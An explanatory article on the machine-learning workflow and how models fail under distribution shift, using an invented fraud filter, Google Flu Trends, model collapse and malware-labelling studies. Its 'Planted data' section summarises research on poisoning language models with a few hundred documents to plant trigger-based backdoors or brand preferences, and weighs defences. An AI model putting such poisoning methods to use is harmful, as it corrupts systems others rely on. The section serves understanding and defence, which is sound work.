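# The machine-learning workflow step by step, and where each step fails when the world changes

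## The seven steps and the assumption they share

Supervised machine learning builds a program from examples, whereas older methods used hand-written rules. Developers collect cases whose right answers they already know, such as payments that turned out to be fraudulent or genuine, and run an algorithm that searches for a function, called a model, that reproduces those answers. They then apply the model to cases whose answers nobody knows yet. A case's recorded properties are its features, or input, written $x$, and its right answer is its label, written $y$.

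Many beginners first learn the machine-learning workflow as a list of seven steps. Yufeng Guo, the presenter of Google's Cloud AI Adventures videos, popularised the list in August 2017 with *The 7 Steps of Machine Learning*, published as both an article and a video. His example is a program that tells wine from beer by colour and alcohol content.

1. Gathering data starts from drinks bought in a shop and ends with a table that gives the colour, the alcohol content and the right answer for each.
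2. Preparing the data turns that table into a clean, shuffled one in two parts, a larger part for training and a smaller part (Guo suggests 20 or 30%) for evaluation.
3. Choosing a model takes in what the developer knows about the data and settles on a family of functions, here the straight lines $y = mx + b$.
4. Training takes the family and the training part, begins with random values of $m$ and $b$, corrects them a little after each round of errors, and delivers one particular line.
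5. Evaluation runs the trained model on the part set aside and produces a score.
6. Tuning uses that score to pick better settings for the training process, such as the number of passes through the data or the size of each correction.
7. Prediction takes a new drink without a label and returns "wine" or "beer".

The list spread beyond the video. O'Reilly's *The seven steps of ML*, part of a guide to a Google Cloud certification, repeats it using apples and lemons as the example and credits it to Google. KDnuggets' *Frameworks for Approaching the Machine Learning Process* compares it with a workflow from François Chollet's textbook on deep learning and concludes that the two cover the same tasks. Neither workflow has a step for what happens after the model goes into use. Some practitioners' lists do. The last of the eight steps in O'Reilly's *Machine Learning Project Checklist* is to launch,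 monitor and maintain the system.

Guo compares training to learning to drive, and adds that a driver becomes adept after a year on real roads. The comparison fits step four, but unlike a driver, who keeps learning after the test, a model built by the seven steps stops learning at the end of step six. This matters if the conditions in which the model is used change after that.

### One distribution for past and future

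The assumption behind the seven steps has a standard mathematical form. A single probability distribution $P(x, y)$ governs which inputs turn up and which labels go with them, and every example, past or future, is an independent draw from it. Training looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss on the $n$ past draws,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

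where the loss $\ell$ measures how bad an answer is, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What the developer wants to be small is the expected loss on a fresh draw, $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x), y)]$. A chapter of an online textbook, Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the usual names, empirical risk for the average and risk for the expectation.

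The average loss on the training examples tends to be lower than $R_P(f)$, because training chose $f$ to fit them. Held-out examples played no part in that choice, so their average loss is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$, and its standard error shrinks as the number of examples grows. If a model answers 95% of 10,000 held-out cases correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.2 percentage points.

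That margin covers only sampling error. If future cases come from another distribution $Q$, the loss that people experience is $R_Q(f)$, but a held-out sample from $P$, however large, estimates $R_P(f)$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between the two is at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A small change therefore does limited harm, and a large one may also do little if it doesn't affect the cases that the model gets right. But the held-out score by itself guarantees future performance only if $Q = P$.

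Guo's tutorial relies on this assumption at nearly every step. It treats the drinks bought on the shopping trip as representative of all the drinks the program will ever classify. Guo recommends shuffling the data because what a drink is does not depend on the drink before it. That is true of drinks, but payments have dates, and shuffling them erases the order in which fraud changed, so developers who expect change divide their data by date instead. Evaluation, he writes, is "meant to be representative of how the model might perform in the real world", and tuning then picks the settings that would have worked best on past data.

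Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues observed in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) that textbook methods assume data have the same distribution in training and in use, but almost any analysis of real data violates this assumption. Their example is a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. Holzinger and Colletti write in *Drift Happens* (2026) that the assumption rarely holds in practice, and that a model with high accuracy on held-out data from the same period as its training data may fail on later inputs.

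An environment is stationary if the distribution $P_t(x, y)$ is the same at every time $t$, and non-stationary if it changes with $t$. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution it is used on, including differences that don't come from change over time. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men, using blood from patients as the sick cases and blood from university students as the healthy ones. The two groups would have been easy to separate because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. The shift here did not depend on time, because no real patient population would have matched this data on any date.

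### An invented fraud filter

A hypothetical payment-fraud filter screens 100,000 payments a day, and 1% of them are fraudulent. This 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the class of interest. The filter flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
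| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the filter flags, 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that it flags, 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, 800 out of 1,790, or 44.7%. More than half of the flagged payments are genuine, despite the false positive rate of only 1%, because genuine payments outnumber frauds 99 to 1.

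The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.447 \times 0.80}{0.447 + 0.80} \approx 57.3\%.$$

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A filter that flagged every payment would have perfect recall and 1% precision, and its F1 would be about 2%. Accuracy, the share of all payments classified correctly, is of little use here because a filter that flagged nothing would reach 99.0%, while the example filter reaches 98.8%.

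The bank gets labels in two ways. Staff can check 200 payments a day (the label budget), or about one in nine of those flagged. For the rest, the bank waits for customers to dispute charges they do not recognise, which can take up to 60 days. The time between a prediction and its true answer is called the label delay. In 60 days, staff check 12,000 of the six million payments the filter handles.

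### What can change

There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

For the filter, $P(x)$ is the mix of payments customers make, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent. $P(y)$ is the base rate of fraud, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what fraudulent and genuine payments each look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) used these factors to organize a literature in which the same idea went by several names and some names referred to more than one idea.

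In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, many customers might start paying by phone while each kind of payment stays exactly as risky as before. The preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, summarising a chapter by Amos Storkey, notes that covariate shift is harmless if the model's account of $P(y \mid x)$ is true. But real models are approximations, and they tend to fit best where training examples were plentiful. If the bank had few phone payments to train on, the filter's estimates for them were always poor, and those estimates now affect many more cases.

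Label shift changes $P(y)$ but not $P(x \mid y)$. Suppose the base rate of fraud halves to 0.5%, while frauds and genuine payments look the same as before. Recall and the false positive rate don't change, because each is a proportion within one class. The same filter now catches 400 frauds out of 500 and raises 995 false alarms, so its precision falls from 44.7% to 28.7%. Guo's tutorial gives an example of label shift without using the term. If the shopping trip yields far more beer than wine, the model will lean towards predicting "beer" and do badly where the two are equally common.

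Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a run of small charges from an unfamiliar merchant may once have meant that a thief was testing a stolen card, but the pattern becomes innocent when a popular app starts billing its users that way. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) defines the term as a change over time in the relation between inputs and target. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns models that track what students know, calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because $P(y \mid x)$ is what a supervised model estimates.

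These categories overlap. Label shift usually changes $P(y \mid x)$ too. In the example above, a flagged payment had a 44.7% chance of being fraudulent before the base rate fell and a 28.7% chance afterwards. It therefore makes sense to reserve "concept drift" for changes in $P(y \mid x)$ that a new base rate cannot explain. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate covariate shift from label shift by the direction of causation. They apply "covariate shift" to problems where the input determines the label, and "label shift" to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. They put credit card fraud in the first group, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. It seems at least as natural to say that fraud determines the behaviour, since a thief will buy different things from the card's owner. On that reading, the base rate of fraud can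 shift by itself.

Researchers also disagree about how often the types mix. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the pure types, and considered them impossible to solve. Holzinger and Colletti write that the types rarely occur in isolation. The later view is more convincing for payments, because whatever brings in new customers or merchants tends to change the mix of payments and their risks together. The pure types are still useful because a repair usually depends on assuming that one factor has stayed fixed.

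The literature also uses other names for these changes. Distribution shift is also called "dataset shift", label shift is called "prior probability shift", and concept drift is called "concept shift" or "real drift". "Virtual drift" means a change in $P(x)$. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) found that still more terms had appeared in the ten years after the attempt to standardise them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three types to today's large pretrained models and reports that these models, too, can make unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

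Changes also differ in their timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each drift a start $d_s$ and an end $d_e$, and calls $w = d_e - d_s$ its width. The width is zero for a sudden change, as when a bank introduces a new kind of transfer overnight, and positive for a gradual one. Specialists often subdivide gradual change. In "gradual" drift in the narrow sense, old and new patterns coexist while the new one takes over. In "incremental" drift, a single pattern slides from one state to another, as when a traffic camera's lens slowly wears. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) showed that earlier definitions of "gradual" could not clearly separate such cases, and for most purposes it is enough to call any change spread over time gradual. Recurring change brings back an old pattern, such as Christmas shopping. *Learning Parameter Distributions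 to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (2020) mentions it alongside the other types.

The timing of a change affects how useful old data are. After a sudden change in the relationship between inputs and labels, training on earlier examples may lead the model to wrong answers. When a pattern recurs, last December's payments may be a better guide to this December than last month's. Gradual change is harder for drift detectors, which are statistical tests for change, to catch because no single day differs much from the day before.

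### Opponents and missing labels

Ordinary drift happens independently of the model. Customers who switch to phone payments are not trying to get past a fraud filter, and the filter may classify their new payments well or badly. Fraudsters lose money on every payment the filter blocks, so they look for payments that go through and make more of those. Altering a case so that a deployed model misclassifies it is called evasion, and it concentrates the change where the model is weakest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give spam, fraud and network intrusion as examples, and note that an adversary can produce any kind of shift. Retraining does not stop evasion, since a new filter gives fraudsters a reason to search again.

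Any change is harder to detect when labels are scarce. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone. The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Tasche (2023) points out that many joint distributions fit the same unlabelled inputs equally well, so even estimating how common each class has become requires an assumption about what stayed fixed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) accordingly limits the unsupervised setting, where there are no labels, to changes in the inputs.

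The invented filter has serious trouble when it faces an active opponent and has few labels. We can compare the day when fraud halved with a day when the amount of fraud is unchanged but fraudsters have reworked half of the frauds the filter used to catch.

| | Original day | Fraud halves | Fraudsters evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Missed | 200 | 100 | 600 |
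| False alarms | 990 | 995 | 990 |
| Flagged | 1,790 | 1,395 | 1,390 |
| Precision | 44.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 40% |

From inside the bank, the two later days look the same. The number of flagged payments differs by five, while the number of false alarms varies by about 30 from day to day by chance. If the staff check 200 flagged payments picked at random, they will find 57 or 58 frauds on either day. A manager could reasonably report that fraud is down. But the bank misses 100 frauds on one day and 600 on the other, and these come to light through disputes that may take 60 days. By then, up to 36,000 frauds have gone through when the manager would have expected 6,000.

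The staff could look for missed frauds by using their 200 daily checks on random payments that the filter did not flag. They would find about one fraud every five days if fraud had halved, and about six every five days if fraudsters were evading the filter. Telling these two cases apart would take about a week, during which nobody would check the roughly 1,400 payments a day that the filter flags.

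## Gathering examples: data that age, sources that change, data that are planted

When the data distribution is stable, more data is better because each new example reduces sampling error. An example from before a change also reduces sampling error, but it biases the model towards the old distribution.

Old data are worth adding to fresh data when the change between them has been small compared with the fresh data's sampling error. Suppose that 10% of payments of a certain kind were fraudulent last year and 4% are now. A bank that estimates the current rate from a large sample of last year's payments will get about 10%, which is 6 percentage points too high, and collecting more of those payments won't fix the error. An estimate from 11 current payments would be about as accurate, with a standard error of 5.9 points. With 100 current payments the typical error is about 2 points, and adding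 100 from last year raises it to 3.5. But if the rate had fallen only to 9%, adding last year's 100 payments would have cut the error from 2.9 points to 2.1.

### What an old example is worth

Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, expressed this trade-off as an exchange rate. The equivalent size of an old dataset is the amount of current data that would train a model to the same loss on current cases. Let $G_0(n)$ be the loss of a model trained on $n$ current examples, $P_0$ the current distribution and $P_t$ the distribution $t$ years ago. Even with unlimited old data, the equivalent size is only

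$$\bar{n}_{\infty,t} = G_0^{-1}\big(H(P_0) + \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_t)\big).$$

Here $H(P_0)$ is the entropy, the loss that no model can avoid. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P_t)$ is the extra loss from using the old distribution to predict the new one. If the two distributions differ, the extra loss is positive and the equivalent size is finite, so a competitor with enough recent data can beat a company with unlimited old data.

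To measure how much current text would match a given amount of old text, Valavi and colleagues divided Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018 by date, mostly into single months. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to predict the next word, using between 1.25 and 40 million words from each period, which showed how loss fell as the training set grew. Then they tested each model on the other periods and calculated how much text from the test period would have given the same loss. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was as useful for training as roughly 50 MB of current text.

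How fast data lose value depends heavily on the subject. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) fitted an exponential curve to the decline in data value for each of Reddit's topic forums and calculated a half-life, the time data take to lose half their value.

| Reddit forum | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| History | over 100 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
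| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The politics data from October 2012 lost most of their value during 2015, as the next presidential election approached, rather than declining steadily as a half-life suggests. The figures also hold only for datasets of about 100 MB. A larger dataset loses a larger share of its value because the formula caps its equivalent size. Reddit also gained many users over these years, and its users took up new topics, so part of the measured ageing probably reflects different people writing rather than the same people changing how they write.

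Valavi and colleagues also showed that deleting old data can improve a model, though they thought it was better to give that data less weight. The choice of how much history to use belongs to the training step.

### When the instrument changes

Data gathered from a website depend on how the site works and how people use it. Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, is the best-known example of a model for which both changed. It estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published that figure with a lag of one to two weeks, and Google hoped to supply it within about a day. Its engineers compared weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches with CDC figures from 2003 to 2007, kept the 45 that matched best, and fitted a linear model to their combined share of all searches.

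Many of those searches were only loosely about flu. Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC (2011) found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that 42% of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as pneumonia, and only 8% concerned flu symptoms. The model worked for winter flu, but in the spring of 2009 a new H1N1 virus caused a pandemic, and people searched for complications less than the amount of illness would have implied. The correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the model picked up about 3% of that wave's excess illness nationally.

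Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new one had a correlation of 0.95 for the first wave, but Google had used data from that wave to build it. It later erred in the other direction, putting flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits at the peak of the 2012/13 season, against the CDC's 6.1%. Olson and colleagues found that the new model explained 94% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's national figures during the period Google had fitted it to, and 73% afterwards.

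Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, reported that Google's flu estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They pointed to changes in the search engine. They thought the common explanation, that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu, might account for one season but not for two years of errors. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Their evidence was that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. That evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the 45 search terms and outsiders could not rerun the model.

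A second objection to Google Flu Trends would have applied even if nothing had changed. Google had matched 50 million search terms to only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by coincidence. The developers had already removed terms about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures did better than Flu Trends.

Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance. The search data were still useful, though. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of CDC and Flu Trends figures. This cut the mean squared error by 44% over five seasons, and by 80% in 2012/13. The correction was possible because the true figures arrived within weeks.

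### Planted data

Nobody was trying to deceive Google Flu Trends, but someone with a reason to deceive a model can plant data during collection so that the model trained on it misbehaves. This is called poisoning, and unlike evasion, it changes the model itself. A fraudster might make harmless payments that share an unusual feature, so that the bank records them as genuine and the next version of its filter treats that feature as a sign of a genuine payment. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

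Frequent collection from open sources helps a model keep up with change, but it also gives attackers more chances to plant data. If each collection had an independent 1% chance of taking in an attacker's material, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be 1% with a single annual collection and 41% with weekly collections. The attacker can also study each new version of the model before trying again.

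A few hundred planted documents can corrupt a language model even when its training dataset is very large. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave each model training text in proportion to its size. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

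The number of planted documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data. Limiting each source to 0.1% of the data would give little protection here, because for the largest model that limit would allow about 600 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

Anthropic cautions that the finding may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety measures. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The result also does not apply to every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much planted text harmed a model's predictions on clean text, and found that sensitivity depended on the model's size and how far training had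 progressed.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over a rival. After being trained as assistants, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and models with 709 million kept less than 15%. Later training may therefore protect larger models better, at least against planted opinions.

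### Defences and what they cost

A collector can record where each example came from and when, and remove everything from a source that turns out to be compromised. This helps less when strangers can write on trustworthy sites. Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments on ordinary web pages, without posting anything on live sites, and estimated that about 0.13% of crawled pages could bring such text into a training set. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the training collection they examined.

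The usual quality filters hardly distinguished planted text from the comments it replaced. They passed 5.5% of pages with planted text and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so they blocked most planted text only by rejecting most pages of both kinds. Using a language model to rewrite the training text removed cruder poison, such as gibberish, but left about two-thirds of the planted opinions.

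Holding back new data for a while gives people time to discover that a source is compromised, but it also delays genuine examples. Suppose a new scam brings the bank 50 frauds a day and the filter misses them all. If the bank keeps new examples out of training for 30 days, 1,500 of these frauds will go through before the filter can learn from the first. Outlier checks, which remove examples unlike those already collected, can also remove genuine new ones. A check based on last year's payments could have rejected the first genuine phone payments along with anything an attacker had planted.

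Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the planted data first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This argument is strong for a model that developers train once and examine at length, but weaker for a filter that a bank retrains every week, since there is less time for inspection and the attacker soon gets another turn. A bank could reduce the harm from delay by having staff check a sample of the unfamiliar cases and admit the genuine ones early, although this would use some of its label budget.

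### Data made by other models

Newly collected web data also contain model-generated text and images. If a model is trained on this material and its output is used to train another, errors can accumulate. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. One cause is that samples can miss rare cases. If a rare kind makes up 1% of real cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that only reproduces what is in a sample without the rare kind will never generate it, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output.

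The risk of collapse depends heavily on whether real data stay in the collection. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) states that replacing the whole training set in each generation can lead to unlimited degradation. For the simple task of estimating a normal distribution, it argues that keeping all earlier data and adding to it can avoid collapse, even as real data become a vanishing share of the total.

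Accumulation is closer to how people build web collections, but it may not fully prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another paper arguing that accumulation only delays it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Adding fresh data can also fail if there is too little of it. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studied models that generate data by removing noise step by step, errors still built up when 10% of each generation's training data were fresh and real.

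Researchers disagree partly because they define "model collapse" differently. Some mean a decline that continues until the model is useless, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts any model that does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off at a high value has collapsed only in the second sense. The case for serious harm is strongest when synthetic data replace real data, while the evidence is divided for a growing archive that keeps its real data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic test, in which new real data and model output both accumulate while the share of real data falls, and measures how many generations pass before performance drops below a set level.

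The studies of normal distributions and diffusion models assume that the true distribution stays fixed. When it changes, the old real data that help prevent collapse go out of date. Model output goes out of date too, because it reflects the period its model learned from, regardless of when it appears online. Someone who collects recent pages to keep up with changing language may therefore get patterns that are several years old.

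## Getting labels: few, late and chosen by the model

Recent data help a supervised model only once they are labelled with the right answers. For a language model, the text already contains the labels, because each label is the next word. But people have to find out whether a payment is fraudulent or an app is malicious. Such labels are scarce and often late, and staff tend to label the cases that the current model has already flagged as suspicious.

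### Eighty reviews a day

Much of the research on scarce labels concerns malware. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play, while an average company does about 80 manual reviews a day. At those rates, people could check 0.8% of the apps.

Both numbers are assumptions. *MaMaDroid* (2017), a paper on an Android malware detector, assumed 10,000 submissions a day to work out whether 64 processor cores could get through a day's apps in under two hours. The paper reports finding no accurate count of submissions. The total number of apps in the store grew by a couple of thousand a day, but the number Google removed was unknown, and the paper calls 10,000 "likely an upper bound". The 80 comes from *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015), where it is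 a review budget for an experiment rather than a measurement of what companies can do.

Miller and colleagues used 1.1 million program files that people had submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a website that runs each file through dozens of antivirus products. They retrained a detector every week. Without reviewers, it caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Ten reviews a day raised this to 77%, and 80 a day to 89%, so the first ten reviews added half a percentage point each and the next seventy less than 0.2 points each. About 1,200 files arrived each day, so 80 reviews covered nearly 7% of them. The reviewers in these tests were simulated and always right. When the simulated reviewers missed 10% of malware and labelled 5% of harmless files as malware, detection fell from 89% to 82%.

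### How old the newest labels are

In the fraud example, the bank can count a payment as genuine only after 60 days without a dispute. If it retrains the filter every 30 days, the newest fully labelled payment in the training data is 60 days old on the day of retraining and 90 days old just before the next retraining. Weekly retraining would lower that maximum age to 67 days, but no schedule can bring it below 60.

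The bank could train on more recent payments and treat those without a dispute as genuine. But if half of all victims complain within 30 days, half of the undetected frauds from a month ago would be labeled genuine in the training data. The mislabeling would be worst for new schemes, because all their victims are recent.

Antivirus labels have the same bias. Among the files that VirusTotal scanned more than once, Miller and colleagues found that 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost as many. They also measured how much the delay reduces detection, at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector trained with correct labels from the start caught 92% of malware. This fell to 84% when the correct label arrived one week after a file first appeared, 80% when it arrived after four weeks, and 76% when the detector was trained on the labels available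 at each retraining date. The first week of waiting therefore accounted for half of the 16-point loss.

### Which cases people check

The bank's own staff can label a payment the same day, but can check only 200 a day. If they pick flagged payments at random, they find about 90 frauds a day, since 44.7% of flagged payments are fraudulent. They find none from a new scheme that the filter scores low, so retraining on these labels mostly trains it on the kinds of fraud it already catches. If they pick from all payments at random, they find two frauds a day, and they find a case of a new scheme that makes up 0.1% of payments about once every five days.

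Suppose the bank spends $k$ of its daily checks on random payments and the rest on flagged ones. For each check it moves from a flagged payment to a random one, the bank confirms about 0.437 fewer frauds, because 44.7% of checks on flagged payments find fraud, compared with 1% on random payments. In return, each fraud in the new scheme has a $k/N$ chance of landing in the random sample, where $N$ is the 100,000 payments a day. On average, $N/k$ of these frauds will happen before staff see one, which is 500 frauds with 200 random checks a day and 5,000 with 20. This number doesn't depend on the scheme's size, because a scheme twice as common produces frauds twice as fast but takes half as long to find.

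If a new scheme appears every $T$ days, and a missed fraud counts the same as an unconfirmed one, the total cost per scheme is

$$C(k) = 0.437\,kT + \frac{N}{k}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad k^* = \sqrt{\frac{N}{0.437\,T}}.$$

The bank should use about 50 of its 200 checks on randomly chosen payments if a new scheme appears every 90 days, and about 87 if one appears every month.

The formula leaves out disputes, which eventually reveal a scheme too. A scheme that makes up 0.1% of payments gets through 6,000 frauds in 60 days if nobody looks for it, so finding it after about 2,000 prevents many more. A scheme a tenth of that size gets through only 600, and disputes will usually expose it before a random check does. The formula also assumes that the filter can learn the pattern from one example. If it needs ten, random checks take ten times as long to supply them.

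### Letting the model choose

Active learning is meant to find useful cases faster than random selection would. In the form most common in malware research, developers collect a batch of new cases, and the current model gives each one a score $f(x)$ between 0 and 1. A selection rule ranks the cases, an analyst labels those at the top, and the developers retrain the model with the new labels included.

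Uncertainty sampling picks the cases to label whose scores are closest to 0.5, where $|2f(x)-1|$ is smallest, because a label for a payment scored 0.99 would probably confirm what the filter already predicts. (The same rule can pick out cases on which a model should refuse to decide.) However, the chosen cases may be near-copies of each other, such as 200 payments to one merchant. The rule also never picks cases that the model gets confidently wrong, such as payments from a new fraud scheme that score 0.02.

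Diversity sampling ignores the score and selects unfamiliar cases. One method, CoreSet, repeatedly picks the case farthest from everything already chosen. It could find the new scheme if the scheme's payments have unusual features, but it will also select harmless oddities for checking.

Gradient-based selection combines the two ideas. A method called BADGE calculates how much each case would change the model if the model's own prediction for it were true. For a linear model, the part of this change that belongs to class $i$ is

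$$\psi_i(x) = \big(f_i(x) - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(x) = i]\big)\,x,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the predicted probability of class $i$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class. The bracket is close to zero for confident predictions, so uncertain cases have longer vectors, while the features $x$ determine which way each vector points. BADGE then picks cases whose vectors lie far apart, which yields uncertain cases of different kinds. It still tends to miss confident mistakes. A payment scored 0.02 has a multiplier of 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the most uncertain payment, so a bank that used BADGE would still need some random checks.

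### How far a tenth of the labels goes

In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (March 2026), Minnei, Manca and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets. The Windows dataset, EMBER, contains 1.5 million files from 2017 and 2018, about half of them malicious. The detector started with one month of labelled files and then received a new batch each month. The Android dataset, ELSA, has nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The initial training used 75,000 apps, and another 137,500 arrived in ten quarterly batches. The researchers tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on both datasets. On the Android data they also tested a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies by a weighted sum of features.

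After each test, an analyst labelled between 1% and 10% of the batch, and the detector trained on everything labelled so far. The table gives average F1 and recall in per cent, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. "Uncertainty" here means the version that ranks cases by entropy.

| Labels for new data | Android, SVM: F1 / recall | Android, forest: F1 / recall | Windows, forest: F1 / recall |
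|---|---|---|---|
| None (no retraining) | 80.0 / 74.9 | 78.1 / 71.9 | 66.3 / 56.6 |
| 1%, random | 78.5 / 72.9 | 78.0 / 71.6 | 76.7 / 67.0 |
| 1%, uncertainty | 80.9 / 76.0 | 78.4 / 72.5 | 68.3 / 59.4 |
| 1%, CoreSet | 79.9 / 74.8 | 76.0 / 69.1 | 64.8 / 55.7 |
| 1%, BADGE | 82.9 / 78.6 | 80.1 / 74.4 | 78.3 / 69.0 |
| 2%, BADGE | 84.0 / 80.2 | 83.1 / 78.6 | 81.9 / 73.5 |
| 5%, BADGE | 85.0 / 81.5 | 84.0 / 79.8 | 86.5 / 79.6 |
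| 10%, random | 81.6 / 76.6 | 81.4 / 76.0 | 86.5 / 79.0 |
| 10%, uncertainty | 85.5 / 82.3 | 83.6 / 79.3 | 90.4 / 85.5 |
| 10%, BADGE | 86.3 / 83.5 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 90.3 / 84.8 |
| 100% (full labelling) | 85.4 / 82.2 | 86.1 / 83.1 | 91.4 / 86.7 |

With 10% of the labels, BADGE came within two F1 points of full labelling in every case and slightly exceeded it for the SVM. With 1%, it achieved between a quarter and just over half of the F1 gain from full labelling.

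Random choice at 1% was slightly worse than no retraining on the Android data, but on the Windows data it beat uncertainty sampling by more than eight F1 points. One likely reason is that it found more malicious examples in the Windows data. One per cent of an average Windows batch is about 600 files, half of them malicious, while 1% of an Android batch is about 140 apps, about 14 of them malicious. The Windows detector had also lost more of its performance, so its scores were a poorer guide to which files to label. The bank's case is closer to the Android one, since 200 random checks find two frauds.

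Some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Minnei and colleagues tested three formulas for uncertainty, which should all rank cases identically when there are only two classes. They gave identical results for the SVM, but for the Android forest with a 1% budget their F1 scores ranged from 76.3 to 78.5, presumably because of tied scores and randomness in training. BADGE's two-point gain over no retraining in that column is therefore weak evidence that it helps, unlike its twelve-point gain on Windows. Minnei and colleagues also give overlapping dates for the Android data, with training data from 2017 to 2021 and test data from January 2020 to June 2022. Unless that is a mistake, some of the test data were no newer than the training data.

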